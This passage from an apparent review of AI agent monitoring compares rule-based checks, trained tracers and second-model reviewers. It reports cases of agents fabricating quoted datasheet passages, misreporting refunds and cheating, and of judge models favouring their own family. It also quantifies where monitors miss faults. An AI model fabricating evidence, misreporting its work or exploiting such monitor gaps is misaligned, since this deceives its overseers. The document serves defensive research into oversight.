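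The evidence that the description doesn't help is weaker than the evidence that the list does. With 114 pairs, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so it could have missed a benefit from the description as large as the list's.

*Outcome Monitors* also compared the notes with a second-model reviewer, which read each proposed call before it ran and could send it back up to five times. On another 80 tasks, the notes raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points. The reviewer raised it by 3.75, which could be due to chance. The notes added 7% to the cost of the runs, and the reviewer added 498%. But the set-up favoured the monitor, because the faults were in the tool results and the reviewer judged calls, so it could respond to a corrupted result only when the agent proposed its next action. A reviewer that read each result as it arrived might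 do better.

In runs without faults, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, so false alarms did not lower overall completion. The monitor seems to have helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail, though some of these differences may be chance variation between attempts. If the true harm were at the upper end of its uncertainty range and the true benefit at the lower end, about a third of all runs would need to contain a fault for the monitor to do more good than harm. An operator whose tools rarely fail should therefore test it on ordinary runs first.

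### Checking which tools the agent used

Even simpler rules can check only whether the agent called the tools it needed, ignoring the content of the result. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, developed such rules after an accident with their agents at the chip maker Infineon. The agents extract values such as operating temperatures from datasheets for electronic components. One model, Qwen, gave correct values without opening a datasheet, because a setting that forced its answer into a fixed format had also prevented it from calling tools. It invented the passages it claimed to quote. These runs passed a comparison with the correct values, and only the record of tool calls showed the problem.

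Ye and Lin wrote two rules for runs that produce a correct value, neither of which uses the value itself. One flags the run if the agent never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags it if the agent opened the datasheet but used neither the text search nor the table reader, which it would need for a second look.

To test the rules, they planted 50 silent failures by withholding one group of tools or the other and inserting a correct value. The rules flagged all 50 and none of 207 ordinary runs.

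Both results need qualification. The planted failures lacked exactly the calls that the rules check for, so the rules could not have missed them, as Ye and Lin point out. Agents in the 207 ordinary runs extracted only 25 different values, and if each value counts once, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%. Every ordinary run also used the search or the table reader at least once, so the second rule flags only very unusual runs.

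The same kind of rule works for the run in which agent A reports a refund without calling the refund tool. A program can check that every reported refund has a matching call and a successful result. The rule doesn't help if A refunds order 4471, because A did call the tool.

There is little evidence from real use yet. Infineon's service had handled 126 jobs, but the logging covered only 17 of them, and the rules had not flagged any. A person had found the original failure by reading a trace.

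### A trained tracer, and one that uses no model

Instead of writing rules, developers can train a model on examples of failures. AgenTracer, the 8-billion-parameter model in the Who&When comparisons, used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving a score for each attempt at a task, to learn to name the responsible agent and step. It beat the original procedures on both parts of Who&When, but its positional lift was clearly above zero only on the algorithm-generated part.

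FALAT and ErrorProbe have since scored higher without special training, but they use larger models and several stages. The main advantage of a tracer like AgenTracer may therefore be that it costs less to run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* recommends training small models on full traces, which would combine two of the remedies, but it did not test this.

It is less clear whether trained reviewers work well on systems they have not seen. Advani's word-counting classifiers, for example, did worse on an unfamiliar service. A company that runs one agent for a long time might not need its reviewer to work on other systems, and it could collect its own training examples, or the successful runs that the activation detector needs.

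Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, goes further and uses no language model to find the cause. The program, AgentTrace, draws a graph in which each action is a point. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and actions that produce data to those that use it. Starting from the visible error, it follows the links backwards and gives each earlier action a score:

*score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence*

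Position covers where an action falls in the run and how far it is from the error. Structure covers how strongly the action is linked to other actions. Content includes words such as "error" or "maybe". Flow covers changes of agent and the importance of the agent's role, and confidence covers how certain the agent said it was. The action with the highest score is the suspected cause.

In one example, a coding agent wrote a faulty comparison at step 3, a reviewing agent approved it, and the program crashed at step 5. AgentTrace identified step 3 as the cause, while GPT-4 chose step 5, where the crash occurred. Across 550 invented failures, AgentTrace found the cause in 94.9% of cases and GPT-4 in 68.5%. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

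These scores are weak evidence about real failures. Wang generated the runs from templates and planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, so using position alone identified the cause in 87.3% of cases. Wang compared AgentTrace with rules that always name the first action or the one before the error, which were right in 3.6% and 12.7% of cases. But a rule that always named the more common of steps 2 and 3 would be right at least 30% of the time. The benchmark also seems easier than Who&When, where GPT-4o found the right step far less often.

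The published formula makes a result as high as 87.3% harder to explain. The position score averages four features, two of which measure an action's place from the start and from the end, so they cancel each other out. In a run without branches, the other two, depth in the graph and distance from the error, also cancel out. The score could then separate actions only where the graph has shortcuts or branches. The result may be this high because the program calculates the score differently from the formula, or because the templates produce graphs with a very regular shape.

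Wang argues that early mistakes really are common because later agents build on the first plan. TraceElephant partly supports this, since decisive steps came early in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. In CaptainAgent, however, they were spread across the run, and in SILENT-Bench most came at the end. Position weights that suit one system could therefore favor the wrong steps in another. AgentTrace also needs a visible error to start from, so it cannot trace a silent failure.

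### Faults that no rule describes

Rules work much less well on faults that the rule writers did not anticipate. *Outcome Monitors* tested this with eight fault types based on real production incidents, written by someone who did not know which kinds of rules the monitor used. The detection rate fell to about 46%, and completion did not improve. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that affected a structured value, such as a number or a status, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text while leaving it plausible. A rule can require a price to be positive, but the monitor has no comparable rule to check whether a product description is true.

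Ye and Lin's rules have a similar gap. In 100 further runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents had all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or the contents of another component's datasheet. These runs broke no rules because the agents had made the required calls. The agents answered in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet, including one in which Claude gave a motor driver's temperature range when asked about a light sensor. The agents gave no answer in the other 92 runs, so the models themselves may have prevented most of the errors that the rules would have missed.

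Checking whether the quoted text appears in the right datasheet would catch some of these cases. An exact search flagged all 11 runs where the agent had stored a quotation, but five of those agents had already declined to answer. A correct answer that paraphrased the right datasheet would also fail this check.

AgentRx can check for more kinds of violations because a language model applies some of its rules. For example, one of its generated rules requires the customer to confirm an order change before the agent makes it. Customers can agree in many ways, so a model has to decide whether a reply counts as confirmation. The model is told to ignore any criterion it cannot clearly decide and to pass the step if no clear violation remains. This should limit false alarms, but it also lets doubtful cases through.

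Even so, AgentRx's judge correctly classified none of the τ-bench failures in which the user's request lacked necessary information, with or without the violation log. These were a third of the τ-bench failures. In one, the task called for a black lamp without saying which, and the shop had several. The tool accepts any valid item number, so a check of the call alone would pass whichever lamp the agent picked. A reviewer has to work out from the conversation that the agent should have asked which lamp the user wanted.

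## What a second model's review is worth at these rates

Suppose a share *p* of all runs fail. The reviewer flags a share *r* of the failed runs (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Then:

*missed failures, as a share of all runs = p(1 − r)*

*precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)*

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 runs, using two pairs of rates. The first pair comes from Kraishan's agents, which detected 58.8% of quiet tool failures and flagged 26.8% of sound results as faulty. The second is close to what the best models achieved on METR's transcripts of cheating agents. The two pairs come from different tasks, and Kraishan's rates are for single tool results rather than whole runs, so they illustrate the formulas but don't predict how a particular reviewer would perform.

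| Failure rate | Detection / false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision | Failures among approved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.8% / 26.8% | 59 | 41 | 241 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 58.8% / 26.8% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 265 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 85% / 5% | 85 | 15 | 45 | 65% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 85% / 5% | 8.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 15% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the reviewer flags 300 runs, and one in five of them contains a failure. If only 1% of runs fail, just one in 46 of the same reviewer's flags is correct, because nearly all of them fall on the 990 sound runs. Catching every failure would raise precision to only 3.6%, whereas lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 11%.

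More than half of the flags are right only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*r* + *f*). That threshold is 31% for the first pair of rates and 5.6% for the second.

The last column shows the chance that an approved run failed. With the first pair of rates, that chance is 5.9%, only somewhat lower than the 10% for a run that nobody reviewed.

False alarms also add up within a run. If a reviewer checks ten calls separately, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will flag about 40% of the runs in which every call is sound.

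### Adding a second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to use two reviewers and investigate every run that either of them flags. If each misses a share *m* of the failures and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

*share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)*

If two reviewers each catch 60% of failures, each has a miss rate *m* of 0.4. If their misses are independent, together they miss 16% of failures and catch 84%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, together they miss 28% and catch 72%, so the second reviewer adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

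The same formula applies to false alarms. The next table assumes 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10% for each reviewer.

| Rule for flagging a run | Correlation | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | – | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Either of two flags it | 0 | 84 | 171 | 33% |
| Either of two flags it | 0.5 | 72 | about 130 | 36% |
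| Both flag it | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Both flag it | 0.5 | 48 | about 50 | 49% |

Letting a second reviewer raise an alarm alone catches more failures, but it also means investigating more sound runs. Correlation between the reviewers does the most damage when a developer treats their agreement as confirmation. When both reviewers flag a run, they are right 80% of the time if they are independent, but only about half the time if they are correlated.

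### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

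Models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance without working alike, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

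Studies of models as judges have found similar overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more than its best member at 71.8%.

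Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more such judges would not raise that above 2.6. Many of the items are ambiguous, which could explain part of the correlation, but human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets.

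Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different providers didn't help much. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

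Faulty labels could inflate these figures, because accurate judges all appear to make the same error when a label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred in 4% of cases, the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the result for ten smaller judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their results much less.

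Combining strong and weak models reduces the overlap in errors, since the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to the six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%, so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

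If these correlations applied to missed failures, two reviewers that each catch 60% of failures would together catch 71% at a correlation of 0.56 and 82% at 0.07. However, the judges in these studies compared answers or sentences, not tool calls. Combining different models helped on the agent logs in MP-Bench.

### When the reviewer resembles the agent

A single reviewer is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Kim and colleagues show how this happens by using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, which lowers the detection rate. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong itself, which raises the false-alarm rate.

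Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 other models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much more similarly each judge and model answered multiple-choice questions than their accuracy alone would predict. The judges then graded the models' free-text answers without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and grade was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version).

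Clear criteria do not remove a model's bias toward its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models predict whether code would pass particular tests, which a program could then check. For code that failed a test, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work with how often it wrongly passed work from unrelated models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed its own failures 1.8 times as often, and GPT-5 passed its own 20 times as often. GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is because GPT-5 was right in 97% of cases overall and rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest rate for its own would produce a large ratio. On simple formatting instructions, its ratio was 1.5, which could have been due to chance. A vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

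Researchers disagree about whether such results show favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that measures of self-preference mix bias with the quality of the answers. A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge may struggle to spot its mistakes. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias remains when they control for difficulty. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because switching to a reviewer from another model family helps against favouritism but not against mistakes that every model finds hard to spot.

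In the studies closest to agent review, the effect is smaller or uneven:

- **Coding agents:** in *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the same runs by agents based on these two models. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other. Half of the self-favouring bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, and both judges chose the same overall winner.
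- **Customer service:** in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured agents from their own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B and much smaller for GPT-5.
- **Tool calls:** Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was no more lenient overall towards its own sequences of calls than towards those of four other models. The exception was the order of the calls, where it overrated its own accuracy by 17 points and that of the others by at most one.

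A reviewer may still have an advantage over the agent because the mistake is not in its own earlier output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) showed 14 models the same wrong answer or faulty solution, once as the user's message and once as the beginning of the model's own reply. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. At that rate, a model that corrects 80% of a user's errors would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which shows that the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' agents accepted false calculations from their own tools but rejected them from a user.

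Tsui planted most of these errors, however, and a model may never have made them on its own. He also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these to the same model as someone else's work, it caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. A second copy of an agent may therefore be a weak reviewer. The fresh view helps, but the copy still lacks whatever knowledge the agent lacked. The 14 models do not reason at length before answering, so current reasoning models may catch more.

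Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much changing the reviewer helps by having 37 open models solve problems in nine subjects and check one another's solutions. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, 94.1% of approved runs are sound, compared with 90% of all runs, so the gain is 4.1 percentage points. A system can get this gain by retrying until the reviewer approves.

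The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the checker came from another family. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own in wording and content. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 used them in 1 to 2%.

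Review helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and least with questions that depend on facts. A stale order record is like the factual questions because a reviewer that doesn't know the current record can't work it out.

### Results with and without a reviewer

Catching a failure is useful only if someone or something then repairs it, and a false alarm does harm if it derails a sound run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same tasks with and without a reviewer. They count how many failed runs the reviewer turns into successes (the recovery rate, *c*) and how many successful runs it turns into failures (the disruption rate, *d*):

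*change in success rate = pc − (1 − p)d*

Review helps if *p* is greater than *d*/(*c* + *d*).

Suppose the agent repairs half of the failures a reviewer catches, and one false alarm in ten spoils a sound run. With Kraishan's rates and a 10% failure rate, review would save 29 of 1,000 runs and spoil 24, a net gain of only five. With a 1% failure rate, it would save three and spoil 27.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small reviewer, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks of the kind it was trained on. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run. The researchers tested both methods with and without a correction for overconfident predictions. The table shows the best of these four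 settings for each agent, which favours the reviewer because nobody would know the best setting in advance.

| Tasks | Agent | Success without reviewer | Best success with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 questions) | Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (30 research tasks) | Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
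| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks) | Qwen3 8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The reviewer never improved results on the first two sets of tasks, and it lowered MiniMax's results by more than 25 points on each. It helped a little on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed and so had few successes to disrupt. In a trial of 50 of these tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without a reviewer. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. At those rates, review should help when the failure rate exceeds 82%, and it did help in this trial.

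Wrong predictions explain only part of the harm. On HotpotQA, Qwen's success rate was 51% with the reviewer and 49% in the same test when it was interrupted equally often but at random. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. When interrupted, the agent often dropped the right answer and started searching. A more specific warning raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

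Even a reviewer that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11 points. Both figures are upper limits because they assume the reviewer is never wrong.

By contrast, the fault-finding reviewer that Oh and colleagues tested raised success on the harder tasks by 26 points, although it rejected more than half of the actions it checked. By Vasudev and colleagues' account, so many interruptions should have been harmful. This reviewer probably did better because it tested its objections with read-only calls and gave the agent evidence, while the smaller one mostly gave only a warning. The second-model reviewer in *Outcome Monitors* falls between the two, with no clear gain. Results therefore depend at least as much on what the agent receives after a flag as on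 how accurate the flag is.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers run a trial on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the reviewer, before letting it intervene. A trial of that size can detect a 25-point loss but would often miss a 3-point change.

### Ranking runs or approving them

A reviewer model can point people to possible failures without interrupting the agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends using its detector this way because precision stays low when failures are rare.

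Imperfect flags can save a lot of reading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs failed and people have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they will see about 10 failures. If they choose among the runs flagged at Kraishan's rates, they will see about 20. With the better pair of rates and only 10 failures in the 1,000 runs, the reviewer flags 58 runs. People who read those 58, about 6% of the total, see 85% of the failures, even though five out of six flags are false alarms. A precision of 15% is very good for choosing which runs to read, though it would be unacceptable for blocking runs automatically.

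The argument against relying on the reviewer is that nobody reads the runs it approves, and some of those contain failures. Suppose a team has been reading every run and catching 70% of the 100 failures, so it misses 30. It then adds a reviewer with Kraishan's rates and reads only the runs the reviewer flags. If the team still catches 70% of the failures it reads, it now catches 41 and misses 59. It reads 700 fewer runs but misses almost twice as many failures, and it won't notice the increase if it takes the reviewer's approval as proof that a run is sound.

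Agreement between several reviewers can mislead in the same way. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few cases in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if every judge's vote counted as independent evidence.

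These experiments didn't measure how much less carefully people check a run after a model approves it. A team can limit this risk by also reading a random sample of approved runs. In the first example of this section, 100 approved runs would contain about six failures, enough to show that the reviewer misses many of them. If only 1% of runs fail, a sample of 100 would usually contain one failure or none, so the team would need a much larger sample.

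### Calls that cannot be undone

A missed failure matters less if someone can still repair it. An agent that reads the wrong order record can read the right one, and an agent that wrongly changes a delivery address can usually change it back before the parcel leaves. A refund to a stranger or a message to a customer is much harder to take back.

Reviewing a call before it runs is rarely worth the delay if the call only reads data. A review after the run may be enough for changes that are easy to reverse. Most failures in SILENT-Bench were repairable, because the agent had stopped too early and someone could still complete the task. Replay found an action that made the correct result unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures. That share would be higher for agents that seldom give up, and it misses some lasting harms, such as a wrong message to a customer, that don't change the database.

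A reviewer has to check a payment before it goes through, and a low precision may be acceptable. If a wrong refund costs 40 euros and having a person check a flagged refund costs one euro, then at a precision of 20%, preventing one wrong refund takes five checks and costs five euros. At about 2%, it takes 46 checks and costs more than the refund. The break-even precision is 2.5%. For a transfer of 40,000 euros, checking the reviewer's flags would be worthwhile even if almost all of them were false alarms.

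That calculation covers only the refunds the reviewer flags. At Kraishan's rates, the reviewer would still let 41 of 100 wrong payments through. Another reviewing model would probably miss some of the same ones, while a program that compares the order number in the call with the customer's order number would catch every case like order 4471.

The two most promising methods in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments also work only if the agent's actions have no lasting effects. An agent can undo its last step in a simulated household, but it can't undo a bank transfer. Letting an agent finish two attempts and keeping the better one works for answering a question, but if each attempt issues a refund, the shop pays twice. The agent would have to make both attempts in a copy of the system, or prepare each refund without issuing it, so that the reviewer can choose before any money is sent.
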